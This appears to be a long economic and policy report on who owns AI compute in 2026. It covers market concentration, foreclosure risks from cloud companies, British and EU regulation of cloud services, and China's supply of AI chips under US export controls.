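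The first two or three years of the illustration are much more believable. Anthropic was growing faster than OpenAI in early 2026, and its new contracts show that it can obtain a lot of capacity. If the two developers used nearly half of the world's compute in 2028, cloud companies would depend heavily on them, and the developers' compute could no longer grow much faster than the world total. Epoch AI estimates that quadrupling their compute every year after that would require AI investment to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

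### What a glut would do

The shortage could turn into a glut if demand grew more slowly than companies expect, or if better software let them serve it with far fewer chips. Prices in autumn 2026 show no sign of a glut. But Kress says Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade, so chips may keep arriving for some time after demand weakens.

Rents could then fall a long way, because an owner that has already paid for a chip loses less by renting it out at any price above its running costs than by switching it off. In the cost example, running costs were 37 cents an hour for an H100 and 53 cents for a Blackwell, compared with full costs of $1.75 and $2.45.

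A neocloud with large debts and short contracts would be in the most trouble. If it had to rent out a Blackwell for $1.20 an hour and kept it busy 90% of the time, it would take in about $9,500 a year. After running costs, it would have $4,800 to cover payments of $16,800 on the equipment and the building. Nvidia would suffer too, as a lender, shareholder and guarantor, and would still have to pay for the parts it had ordered.

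If the same computing became much cheaper to rent, a chip owner with long contracts would be safe until its customers ran into difficulty. Anthropic would still owe its minimum payments, while a new competitor could rent at the lower price and undercut it. Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts would become its best ones, because it could soon leave them. Customers who buy tokens would benefit without doing anything, since developers using cheaper chips would compete for their business.

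The hyperscalers could use idle chips for their own products and research. They would have to accept lower profits and probably write down the value of their fleets, but most of them have other large businesses to support them. Oracle, with its heavy debts, is the exception. The others could buy chips and powered sites from failed neoclouds. They might then hold an even larger share of the world's compute, at a time when almost anyone could afford to rent some.

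## Does concentrated ownership of chips harm competition?

Competition authorities often look at market shares first. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of all the companies' percentage shares of a market, so a monopoly scores 10,000 (100²) and ten equal companies score 1,000. Squaring gives large companies more weight, so one company with 20% of a market adds 400 points, while four companies with 5% each add 100 in total.

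Under the merger guidelines that US authorities issued in 2023, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800 points. The threshold had been 2,500 since 2010. The authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged company over 30% of the market. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, kept these guidelines when its leadership changed in 2025.

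Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI compute. The table divides that share among them, using values near the middle of the ranges given earlier for each company.

| Owner | Share of the world's AI compute | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 16.5% | 272 |
| Amazon | 13% | 169 |
| Meta | 11.5% | 132 |
| Oracle | 5% | 25 |
| **Five companies** | **71%** | **1,223** |
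| CoreWeave | 4% | 16 |
| SpaceX | 3% | 9 |
| Everyone else | 22% | 22 to 88 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **about 1,270 to 1,340** |

The low figure for everyone else assumes 22 companies with 1% each, and the high figure assumes five or six as large as CoreWeave. A market of seven or eight equal companies would have the same total. Errors in the estimates make little difference here. The five companies' points would come to about 1,120 if Google's TPU count were at the bottom of its 90% interval, and about 1,290 if it were at the top.

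By this measure, ownership of AI chips isn't highly concentrated. But even a merger of Microsoft's and Amazon's fleets wouldn't be presumed harmful, although the two companies run the largest clouds and many customers choose between them. The merger would add 2 × 16.5 × 13 = 429 points, for a total of about 1,700 to 1,770, and the merged company would own 29.5% of the world's AI compute. The total and the share would both fall just short of the thresholds. The problem is probably that the measure treats all the world's AI chips as one market, while no customer chooses among all of them.

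### Which chips are in the market?

Customers who need AI chips have different possible suppliers. A startup can't rent the chips that Meta uses to choose advertisements. A bank that must keep its data in Britain can't use chips in Texas, and a developer that needs 200,000 GPUs can't get them from a neocloud that owns 5,000.

| Possible market | Index | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips in the world | 1,270–1,340 | The table above |
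| Chips that outsiders can rent | about 1,770 | In millions of H100e: Microsoft 2.1, Amazon 1.7, Google 1.5, Oracle 0.8, CoreWeave 0.7, smaller neoclouds 1.0 |
| The same, without the smaller neoclouds | about 2,310 | For customers who need more than a small neocloud has |
| Cloud spending in the UK | at least 1,825–3,300 | Amazon and Microsoft 30–40% each, Google 5–10% |
| Anthropic's largest compute contracts | about 2,670 | In billions of dollars: Google 121.3, SpaceX up to 120.5, Amazon 110.0, Microsoft 44.9, CoreWeave 6.8 |

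The figures for rented chips depend on the earlier assumptions about how much of its running fleet each company keeps for itself, and the figure of one million for smaller neoclouds is a guess. The rented chips include those that OpenAI and Anthropic already rent. The result is almost exactly at the American threshold, so an expert witness could put it above or below by changing one assumption.

The British market shares come from ARY News' *Microsoft faces second major UK investigation*. They agree with *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), from the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which gives Amazon and Microsoft up to 40% each. The shares cover all cloud services, including ordinary servers and storage. Even at the low end of the ranges, the market is highly concentrated by the American standard.

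Anthropic is only one customer, but its contracts give some idea of who can supply very large blocks of chips. SpaceX owned only 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, yet it may receive nearly 30% of the money from these contracts. Ownership shares can therefore understate the importance of a supplier that rents out most of its chips, just as they overstate Meta's importance to customers.

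A shortage also makes market share a less informative measure of market power. Normally, a small company can't charge too much because customers would go to its competitors. When all the competitors have sold out, customers can't switch, and Oracle could raise the price of old GPUs by 20% with only about 5% of the world's compute. High prices don't prove that anyone has abused market power, though, since a shortage would also raise prices if a thousand small companies owned the chips.

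The evidence of harm would be stronger if owners were holding back capacity to keep prices up, as a cartel does. The largest cloud operators have instead been spending much more on new capacity. Large fleets also produce more per chip, because they can fill bigger batches. If a regulator split Google's fleet into ten companies, the concentration index would fall by more than 500 points, but customers would probably get somewhat less service from the same hardware.

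### When does it pay to refuse a rival?

Suppose a developer rents chips from a cloud company and sells a coding agent that competes with the cloud company's own. The cloud company could refuse the developer's request for more chips, or deliver them six months late. The developer would have to limit or slow its service, and some of its users would leave, a few of them for the cloud company's agent.

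Whether this pays depends mostly on what else the cloud company can do with the chips. At the rate OpenAI seems to have paid in 2025, each H100e earns about $4,000 a quarter in rent. If the developer spends 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, each chip supports about $6,900 of quarterly revenue. If a fifth of that revenue moves to the cloud company's agent, and the agent makes a 40% profit after paying for its own computing, the cloud company gains about $550.

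If the chip then sits idle, the company has given up $4,000 to earn $550. Even winning all of the developer's customers would bring in only about $2,800. But during a shortage, someone else will rent the chip for the same $4,000, so the company earns the $550 without losing any rent. The shortage also makes a hostile refusal hard to recognise, because cloud companies are turning away other customers too.

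The large cloud companies don't seem to have treated their strongest rivals this way. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have sold Anthropic at least $276 billion of capacity, even though Anthropic's best model outranks Google's. Their incentives may be different when a contract lasts for years, because a customer that promises over $100 billion is worth more than the next customer waiting for capacity.

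New suppliers also limit the harm, as Oracle did for OpenAI and SpaceX did for Anthropic, though SpaceX charged a high price. Their entry only partly answers the concern, because foreclosure in competition law includes offering worse terms as well as refusing to supply.

Anthropic and OpenAI could afford to look for chips elsewhere. A developer with $20 million probably can't, and if a cloud company refused it chips in order to use them for its own product, hardly anyone would know. So there is no good evidence that cloud companies have kept large rivals short of chips, and very little evidence either way about small ones.

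### Investments that return as cloud spending

Cloud companies also invest in the developers that rent from them. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 report by FTC staff, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received shares or part of the developers' revenue. In some cases they also received a right to be consulted, some control over decisions, or exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud.

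The FTC's staff thought that such deals could make it harder for other companies to get chips and engineers, and for the developers to change suppliers. The deals could also give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers' technology and business. The report didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law.

These investments can shut out a cheaper cloud company. Suppose a developer plans to spend $100 billion on chips over ten years. A neocloud offers the same chips for 10% less, which would save the developer $10 billion, mostly in later years. A hyperscaler charges the full price but invests $25 billion in the developer, some of it immediately. A developer that is short of cash may well choose the hyperscaler. The hyperscaler gets shares in return, so the investment may cost it very little. The neocloud in this example is invented, but the spending and investment amounts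 are close to those in Amazon's April 2026 deal with Anthropic.

The developer benefits from this deal, or it wouldn't sign. Any harm would come later and fall on other people. If enough developers made the same choice, the neocloud might never grow large enough to push prices down.

Exclusivity was the more serious problem, but it has mostly ended, since OpenAI and Anthropic now both rent from several clouds. The concern that suppliers could misuse what they know about their customers remains. Anthropic raised it in its prospectus, but companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning isn't evidence that any supplier has misused such information.

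A cloud company that owns a stake in a developer also has a reason to treat that developer well. If it owns 10%, it loses 10 cents for every dollar of the developer's value that it destroys by delivering chips late. This protects developers that have cloud investors, but it may make other developers wait longer for chips.

Cloud companies give many startups credits, which are vouchers for free computing. A startup typically builds its product with the cloud company's own tools while the credits last, and then finds it expensive to leave. But credits are also a discount, and free use of chips helps a young company with little money right away. Credits harm competition only if leaving is hard enough that the cloud company can later overcharge the startup by more than the discount was worth.

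### Switching costs and the British investigation

From October 2023 to 31 July 2025, the CMA investigated how hard it is to leave a cloud company. It concluded that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power in the UK. It identified three obstacles for customers: fees for moving data out of a cloud (egress fees), technical barriers to using several clouds together, and the prices that Microsoft charges for its software on other companies' clouds.

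If a cloud company charged 5 cents a gigabyte to move data out, a customer with two petabytes of records would pay $100,000 to move them. A million AI replies of 300 words each take up about 2 gigabytes and would cost 10 cents to send to another cloud. These egress fees therefore matter little to a company that only buys chat replies, but much more to one whose agents have to search all of its records or process video. The engineering work of connecting two clouds probably matters more than the fees to most AI customers. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce that work at least somewhat.

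Microsoft's software pricing is the clearest example of a company using one product to help sell another. According to the CMA, Microsoft charges Amazon and Google much more for some important business software than it charges its own Azure customers. If a customer's Microsoft software cost $100 a month more on Amazon's cloud than on Azure, Amazon would have to charge $100 a month less for everything else combined to win that customer, even if it had better or cheaper AI chips.

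The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the regulator's board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the CMA set legally binding rules for them. In March 2026, the board decided not to open strategic market status cases on cloud services for the time being. The two companies had voluntarily offered to drop egress fees for at least 180 days when a customer switches, reduce them for customers who use several clouds, and connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

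Kip Meek, the former chair of the inquiry, called the decision "perfectly sensible and pragmatic" in The Stack's *AWS Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. Simon Hansford of Civo replied that voluntary commitments are difficult to enforce. Civo is a smaller cloud provider that competes with AWS and Azure and would benefit from strict rules for them. The CMA said that the effect on customers' choice "remains to be seen".

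By October the CMA had concluded that Amazon and Microsoft could do more, and in November it began asking developers about software for controlling access and running applications across clouds (the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026)). It had seen no material progress on Microsoft's software prices, and there it has gone further. It opened an investigation of Microsoft's business software in May and proposed strategic market status for it on 16 October, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027 (the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026)). The CMA may then act on subjects including cloud licensing and AI features, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026).

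The obstacles to competition between clouds that the CMA has documented come from software prices and the difficulty of moving between clouds, so a company could create them without owning any AI chips. City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance* reports that in 2025 the CMA thought AI still had only a limited influence on this competition. The CMA expected that influence to grow because cloud companies and model developers work so closely together.

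### Unequal service that customers can't see

A cloud company can also disadvantage a rival while charging it the same price as everyone else. Besanson and Celani (2026) argue in *The Inference Bottleneck* that this is the most likely form of foreclosure in AI. The company could answer its own assistant's requests first, give outside customers smaller quotas, or keep the newest features for itself for a few months. A customer would notice slow service but couldn't see its place in the queue or tell whether the company's own products were waiting too. The company could blame safety checks, abuse prevention or a shortage of chips, and that explanation might be true.

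Small delays add up when an agent works in many steps. If each of 500 steps takes 0.4 seconds longer, the task takes over three minutes longer. A programmer who tries both products will probably prefer the faster one without learning why it is faster.

The argument draws on the theory of raising rivals' costs, which the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman published in 1983. A company can profit by making its competitors' products worse or more expensive, because some of their customers then switch to it. It doesn't have to sell below cost or drive anyone out of business. Besanson and Celani also cite later work suggesting that a platform may prefer to keep its rivals "living but not thriving", since a wide choice of products attracts customers to the platform.

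Besanson and Celani would support intervention only if three conditions held at once: customers would face real costs or a worse product if they switched, the provider competes with its own customers, and the provider can worsen their service without changing its price. Microsoft, Google and Amazon meet the second and third conditions. So do OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell coding agents to the public and also sell their models to startups that build rival coding agents. The power they describe therefore belongs to whichever company runs the model for customers, even if it rents all its chips.

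Some customers can switch AI models much more easily than others. A startup can often do it by editing a few lines of code, while a hospital may have to repeat months of safety testing. Cloud companies also host one another's models, and Claude is available on several clouds. A customer who finds Claude slow on one cloud can try another, which gives each cloud company a reason to keep its service fast.

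Besanson and Celani propose a test in which an auditor would repeatedly measure how long requests take, how often they fail and how often the provider refuses them. The auditor would compare the results for the provider's own products with those for outside customers with the same region, load and service tier. A gap of more than about 15% that lasted for seven days would need an objective explanation. For example, if the slowest 5% of requests took at least 2.0 seconds for the provider's assistant and at least 2.4 seconds for a rival's, the gap would be 20%.

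Some gaps have harmless causes: an assistant that runs in the same building as the model gets its answers sooner, and two products that share stored results save work. The comparison will also be difficult because Copilot picks among models of different sizes, while an outside customer may always ask for the largest. The 15% threshold is a practical suggestion rather than a measured point at which customers start to leave. An outside auditor can time only its own requests, so it would need the provider's records of requests from the provider's own products.

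If the test and other evidence showed that a provider controlled a bottleneck, the provider would have three duties. It would have to give similar outside customers the same quality of service as its own products. When its model chose a tool or service for a user, it would have to record the options, the choice and any commercial deals that influenced the choice. It would also have to offer similar buyers fair, non-discriminatory terms and settle disputes quickly. Regular audits would check compliance, and penalties would be based on the provider's revenue from inference.

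An equal-service duty could make a large difference when a cloud company serves its own products first, as Microsoft does by serving Copilot before Azure. Suppose a company has 100 chips, its own products need 60 and outside customers need 80. If its own products come first, outside customers get 40 chips, half of what they need. If both groups get the same proportion of what they need, outside customers get about 57 and the company's own products get about 43. The shortage stays the same size, but the company's own users bear more of it. The company would also have less reason to build capacity for its own products, since it would have to share each new chip during a shortage.

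Microsoft's order of priority doesn't by itself prove the kind of harm that Besanson and Celani describe. Copilot and an insurance company's website both use Azure's chips, but they don't compete. Harm would require a rival assistant on Azure to lose customers because Copilot got chips the rival needed. This is quite plausible, and Microsoft had a motive to let it happen, but the essay presents no measurements from any provider.

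### Remedies that can make customers worse off

Governments can try to help customers by making AI companies compete harder on price, or by paying for some of the computing. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) use game theory to show that either policy can fail. Their model has one provider of a large AI model and two companies that adapt it and sell competing products. Harvey and Thomson Reuters, for example, adapted OpenAI's models for lawyers.

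Each company first cleans its own data, which costs money. It then pays the provider to train the model further on that data (fine-tuning), and pays again whenever a customer uses the result. The provider pays for the computing. More fine-tuning makes a better product, so quality depends on what both the provider and the company do. Qian and colleagues measure the benefit to customers as consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay.

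Price competition can backfire because it reduces the reward for quality. Suppose a legal assistant is worth $100 a month to a lawyer and costs $60, which leaves a surplus of $40. A new rule makes prices easier to compare, and the price falls to $50. Both companies now earn less from each customer, so they spend less on fine-tuning, and the assistant makes more mistakes. If it is now worth only $80, the surplus has fallen to $30, and the lawyer is worse off despite the lower price. (These prices are invented.)

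| Policy | When it helps customers | Who else gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| More price competition | Only if computing or data cleaning is expensive | Can raise the two companies' profits and lower the provider's; sometimes everyone gains |
| Subsidies for computing | Only if these costs are low | Sometimes everyone gains |
| More competition on quality | Always | The provider gains and the two companies lose |

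The likely reason for the first result is that companies don't fine-tune much when it is expensive, so a price cut reduces quality less. As computing gets cheaper, price competition may stop helping customers, and subsidies may start to help them. Qian and colleagues therefore think governments should be ready to change policy as costs fall.

It isn't obvious which case applied in 2026. GPU rents rose, but software improvements let each chip do much more work. Whatever the model predicts, a subsidy would have been less useful that year because cloud companies had already sold most of their chips. Beijing's city government spends 100 million yuan a year on such subsidies. If other governments had spent similar sums in 2026, much of the money would probably have gone to the chips' owners as higher rent.

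Rules that help customers compare quality look safer. One example is the FTC's action against DoNotPay, which had falsely claimed that its "robot lawyer" could replace human expertise. But in the model, such rules reduce the profits of the companies selling the products, so those companies could be expected to oppose them. The model has only one provider, so it can't show what would happen if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic competed to supply the two companies. Its results are a reason not to assume that any policy that lowers prices helps customers, but they don't show whether cloud companies own too many chips.

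### Europe names its first cloud gatekeepers

The European Commission has gone further than the British or American authorities. On 8 December 2026 it designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law with special rules for the largest digital platforms. They are the first cloud services to be designated, according to Novinky.cz's *Brusel označil nové gatekeepery. Amazon a Microsoft čekají přísnější pravidla*. The two companies have until June 2027 to comply.

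The DMA normally applies to services that exceed thresholds for measures such as turnover and number of users. The Next Web's *Brussels moves to put AWS and Azure under its toughest tech rules* (2026) explains that neither AWS nor Azure meets these thresholds. The Commission therefore had to argue that they were important gateways anyway. It opened its investigations in November 2025 and set out its case in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). It argued that customers found it costly to leave and that the two clouds had led the market for many years. It added that their capacity and investments seemed to have far outpaced those of competitors.

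To a customer waiting for GPUs, Amazon's spending is the best hope of getting some, but the Commission treats spending on that scale as a sign that competitors can't catch up.

The European Commission also gave AI much more weight than the CMA had eleven months earlier. It found that the companies' AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement", and that the companies seemed to keep much of the new demand within their own services. If so, a business might choose Azure for a particular AI model and then put its databases and ordinary software there as well, which would spread an advantage in AI to markets where chips hardly matter.

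Amazon's cloud division says it will appeal and calls the decision "wrong on the facts and the law", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU tightens competition rules for Amazon, Microsoft cloud services*. Microsoft accuses the Commission of ignoring Google's growing power. Microsoft has an interest in seeing the same rules applied to Google, but it has a point, since Google owns the most AI chips and added the most cloud revenue in the past year. However, the Commission's case rests on how many European businesses already depend on a cloud, and Google has far fewer of those customers, at least in Britain.

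The designation will affect switching between cloud providers more than access to chips. The DMA bans gatekeepers from using their business customers' private data to compete with them, which could limit what Amazon or Microsoft does with information from AI developers. It also requires fair and non-discriminatory access for business users, but only to app stores, search engines and social networks. No rule requires a cloud company to share scarce GPUs equally between its own products and everyone else's.

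The Commission opened a third investigation alongside the other two to examine whether the DMA's rules suit cloud services. It covers barriers to using several clouds, restricted access to data, bundled products and one-sided contracts, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*. The Commission could use it to propose something like Besanson and Celani's equal-service duty, but it would first need evidence that unequal service does harm. No authority is yet known to have found that a cloud company withheld AI chips, or slowed them down, to weaken a rival. The Commission can now demand internal records from both gatekeepers, so it could compare how long Copilot and its competitors wait for an answer on the same chips.

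## How does the ownership of chips affect competition between countries?

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. They had the equivalent of a little over a million H100 chips, which is about as much compute as Oracle had and less than Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta each had.

These figures cover only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China bought openly. They omit smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chips from smaller Chinese makers such as T-Head, owned by the retail and cloud company Alibaba. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, tries to count them all.

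| Source of China's compute | Million H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 | 0.40–0.57 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 0.19–1.35 |
| Chips made in China | 0.90 | 0.56–1.10 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 | 0.60–1.80 |
| **Total** | **2.8** | **1.8–4.8** |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100e that chip makers had sold worldwide. ChinaTalk also estimated how much compute Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, and got nearly the same total. Both estimates could still be far off, and ChinaTalk is confident only that its figure has the right order of magnitude.

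H100e also understates how much inference China's chips can do. To comply with US export rules, Nvidia gave the H20, which it designed for China, about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its best chips, but it kept the memory very fast. ChinaTalk counts China's 1.5 million H20s as 224,000 H100e. Memory speed usually limits text generation, so an H20 could plausibly generate text as fast as an H100. If it does, China's legal imports can generate as much text as 1.7 million H100s, though the H20s would still be slow at processing long documents.

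### Why smuggling doesn't close the gap

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press reports, which describe nearly 300,000 H100e that allegedly left legal supply chains or went missing. Most come from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and one involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI assumes that authorities and journalists have noticed about a quarter of all such cases, though the share could be from 10% to 80%. After allowing for false accusations and for chips that never reached China, it estimates a total of about 530,000 H100e.

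The other method looks at sellers of smuggled chips inside China, who attract some attention because they have to find customers. It multiplies the likely number of sellers by what each one sells and gets about 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Even with 1.6 million smuggled H100e, Chinese companies would have about 3 million in total, compared with Google's 5 million and the five hyperscalers' 14 million. Closing the gap would take many millions more, but the largest known smuggling operations moved tens of thousands of chips each.

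Smuggled chips are probably more useful for inference than for training. Nvidia doesn't service them, and faults disrupt a training run on thousands of chips more than they disrupt a chatbot that runs on many separate groups of eight.

### Enough for chat, too little for agents

If a country has good models but too few chips, its developers have to limit use, answer slowly or offer smaller models. Foreign customers then have a reason to choose an American provider, and their payments help fund the training of an American company's next model. A popular model can also slow its developer's progress, because serving more users leaves fewer chips for training.

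How much this matters depends on what people use AI for. At the rate in the earlier fleet example, which leaves half of the running chips for training and research, 2.8 million H100e could handle 45 billion chat requests a day, or 32 for every person in China. But if each agent task takes 500 requests, the same chips could complete only 90 million tasks a day, or one each for about 6% of the population.

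Chinese companies' statements mostly fit this picture. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports what the two companies told investors in November 2026, days after the US tightened its export rules. Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, said its cloud business mainly does inference and could manage with a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. But its president, Martin Lau, said the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer to train.

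Alibaba expects its cloud business to suffer more. Its cloud revenue grew 53% to $9.1 billion in the third quarter, a fifth of AWS's. Chief executive Eddie Wu said growth could slow to between 30% and 45% in 2027, partly because of the new rules. If revenue would otherwise have kept growing at 53%, this slowdown would leave it 5–15% lower after a year, a loss of $0.7–2.1 billion a quarter. Wu expects growth to return to 50% or more by 2028.

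Wu and Lau both have reason to reassure investors, so their admissions that growth or training will slow are more convincing than their confidence in Chinese chips. Alibaba plans to sell shares in T-Head, which gives Wu another reason to praise T-Head's products.

Inference is already expensive for Alibaba. Its division for AI models and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) in the third quarter, three times as much as a year earlier, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). Alibaba attributed the loss to higher AI spending and the rising cost of running its chatbot, Qwen. With more chips, Qwen could serve more people, but Alibaba would still need to get them to pay.

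DeepSeek's server shortage in early 2025 is weaker evidence of a national shortage. In February, the company stopped accepting new payments from developers for nearly three weeks because it lacked capacity. It ran its whole service on about 1,800 chips that month, a tiny fraction of what Chinese companies owned. DeepSeek had become famous within days, and a small American company in the same position might also have run short of servers.

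The evidence from 2026 is stronger. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and expect it to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

### Huawei, Nvidia and two governments

Huawei has become China's largest source of AI compute, but it started from a low base. It reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. By ChinaTalk's count, Huawei's Ascend chips from 2024 and 2025 add up to about 700,000 H100 equivalents. At the end of 2025, chip makers worldwide were selling that much compute every 16 days.

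Demand for Huawei's chips exceeds supply. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 910C had sold out by August 2026 and that Chinese chips still couldn't fully replace Nvidia's H200. American cloud companies have also sold out of capacity, but they are installing far more chips.

DeepSeek is reportedly ordering 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) puts the cost at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 a chip. By Huawei's announced specifications, each chip has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, so the order equals roughly 80,000 H100 equivalents at $32,000 each, about twice what a Blackwell costs for the same speed. Huawei's chip compares much better at generating text, because its memory is slightly faster than an H100's.

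The order would give DeepSeek more than 40 times the compute that ran its service in February 2025, but only about a fifteenth of what Anthropic was using at the end of that year. DeepSeek is also making Huawei's chips easier for others to use. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, reports that on 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its own models on the chips. DeepSeek says its daily operations have shown that the chips can deliver first-rate inference, but independent tests would be better evidence.

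American export rules explain much, but not all, of the gap. In April 2025 the US began to require a licence for the H20. It lifted this restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. On 8 December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip the US had approved for China, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia received licences but had shipped no H200s by the end of January 2026.

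A policy change could therefore alter China's position quickly. A million H200s would add a million H100e, more than Chinese chip makers had produced in total by the end of 2025. Beijing's restrictions on the H20 suggest that it will accept a temporary shortage to guarantee Chinese chip makers a market.

People disagree about whether US chip controls will work. McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the US should keep its controls. Lau thinks the controls will speed up China's own chip industry. They could both be right, since Huawei's output can grow fast and still fall further behind Nvidia's. For deployment, China needs enough chips for its own users, which doesn't require matching the US.

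### Chinese clouds abroad

Serving foreign customers is harder. Chinese companies have built or rented large data centres in Southeast Asia, where they could legally use Nvidia's best chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 threatens this arrangement. According to BIS (2026), the US agency in charge of export controls, the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips.

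Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits per operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, less than half of what DeepSeek used to run its service in February 2025.

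Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this level have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. If Chinese companies lost all the capacity they rent abroad, ChinaTalk's total would fall from 2.8 million H100e to 1.8 million. The actual loss should be smaller, because the US may grant some licences and the rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). ByteDance, which owns TikTok, may therefore be able to keep using some of its chips in Malaysia to recommend videos, but not to run a chatbot.

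Suppliers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which makes it harder for Alibaba to build data centres there. In September, Alibaba announced a target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032 (China Daily's *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032* (2026)). The target was ambitious but not extraordinary, since Microsoft would add 24 gigawatts in six years at its recent pace. Two months later, Wu said Alibaba might lower the target because governments' policies on compute had changed so much (TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*).

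Alibaba has kept its goal of $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030. Wu expects Chinese chips to become the main source of Alibaba's cloud growth, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*. Most of those chips will probably stay in China for some years, because Chinese customers want more of them than chipmakers can supply.

Alibaba can also serve foreign customers from data centres in China. A message takes about 0.2 seconds to travel from Europe to China and back, which hardly matters in a chat but would add 100 seconds to an agent's task over 500 steps. Some European customers can't send their data to China.

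### Models that run on other companies' chips

A Chinese model can spread abroad without Chinese chips. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with enough hardware can run it. Microsoft and Amazon both offered DeepSeek's R1 to their cloud customers within two weeks of its release in January 2025. DeepSeek didn't have to supply any servers, and American companies could use the model without sending data to China.

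This is good evidence that a country can get its models used without chips, but poor evidence that it can profit from them that way. DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that lets anyone, including Microsoft and Amazon, sell access to it without paying DeepSeek.

When another company runs DeepSeek's model, that company keeps any profit. DeepSeek calculated that its own service would have taken in $562,000 a day in February 2025 if every user had paid the full price of R1, while renting the chips would have cost $87,000 a day. Its real revenue was much lower, because the app was free and many customers got discounts. Competition should keep the other company's profit small, since anyone can offer the same model, but the chips' owner can charge more during a shortage.

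The cloud company also gains most of the control over how people use the model. It sets the price, sees how much customers use the model, and can add safety filters or stop offering it. DeepSeek still decides what to put into the model, including how it answers questions about Chinese politics, though customers can retrain it. Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government can take back a model that people have already downloaded.

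A developer that gives its model away benefits when outside engineers find faults and write software for it, and when some users later pay for a hosted version. But the developer still needs chips to train the next model, and people may stop using its models if better ones appear elsewhere. Open weights reduce the developer's need for inference chips, but Tencent expects the new American rule to slow down training rather than inference.

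Customers who run Chinese models on American clouds still have to compete for scarce chips. Open weights let them use neoclouds or their own data centres instead, but don't add to the world's supply of chips.

### Beijing's draft controls

China may restrict how its best models spread. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but it could still let foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface.

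The draft exempts technology that is already public, so R1 and other published models could keep running on American clouds. Developers who wanted to publish new restricted technology as open source would go through a simpler licensing process. The ministry says most AI technology will remain free to export and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse. Another ChinaTalk article, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, reports that exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

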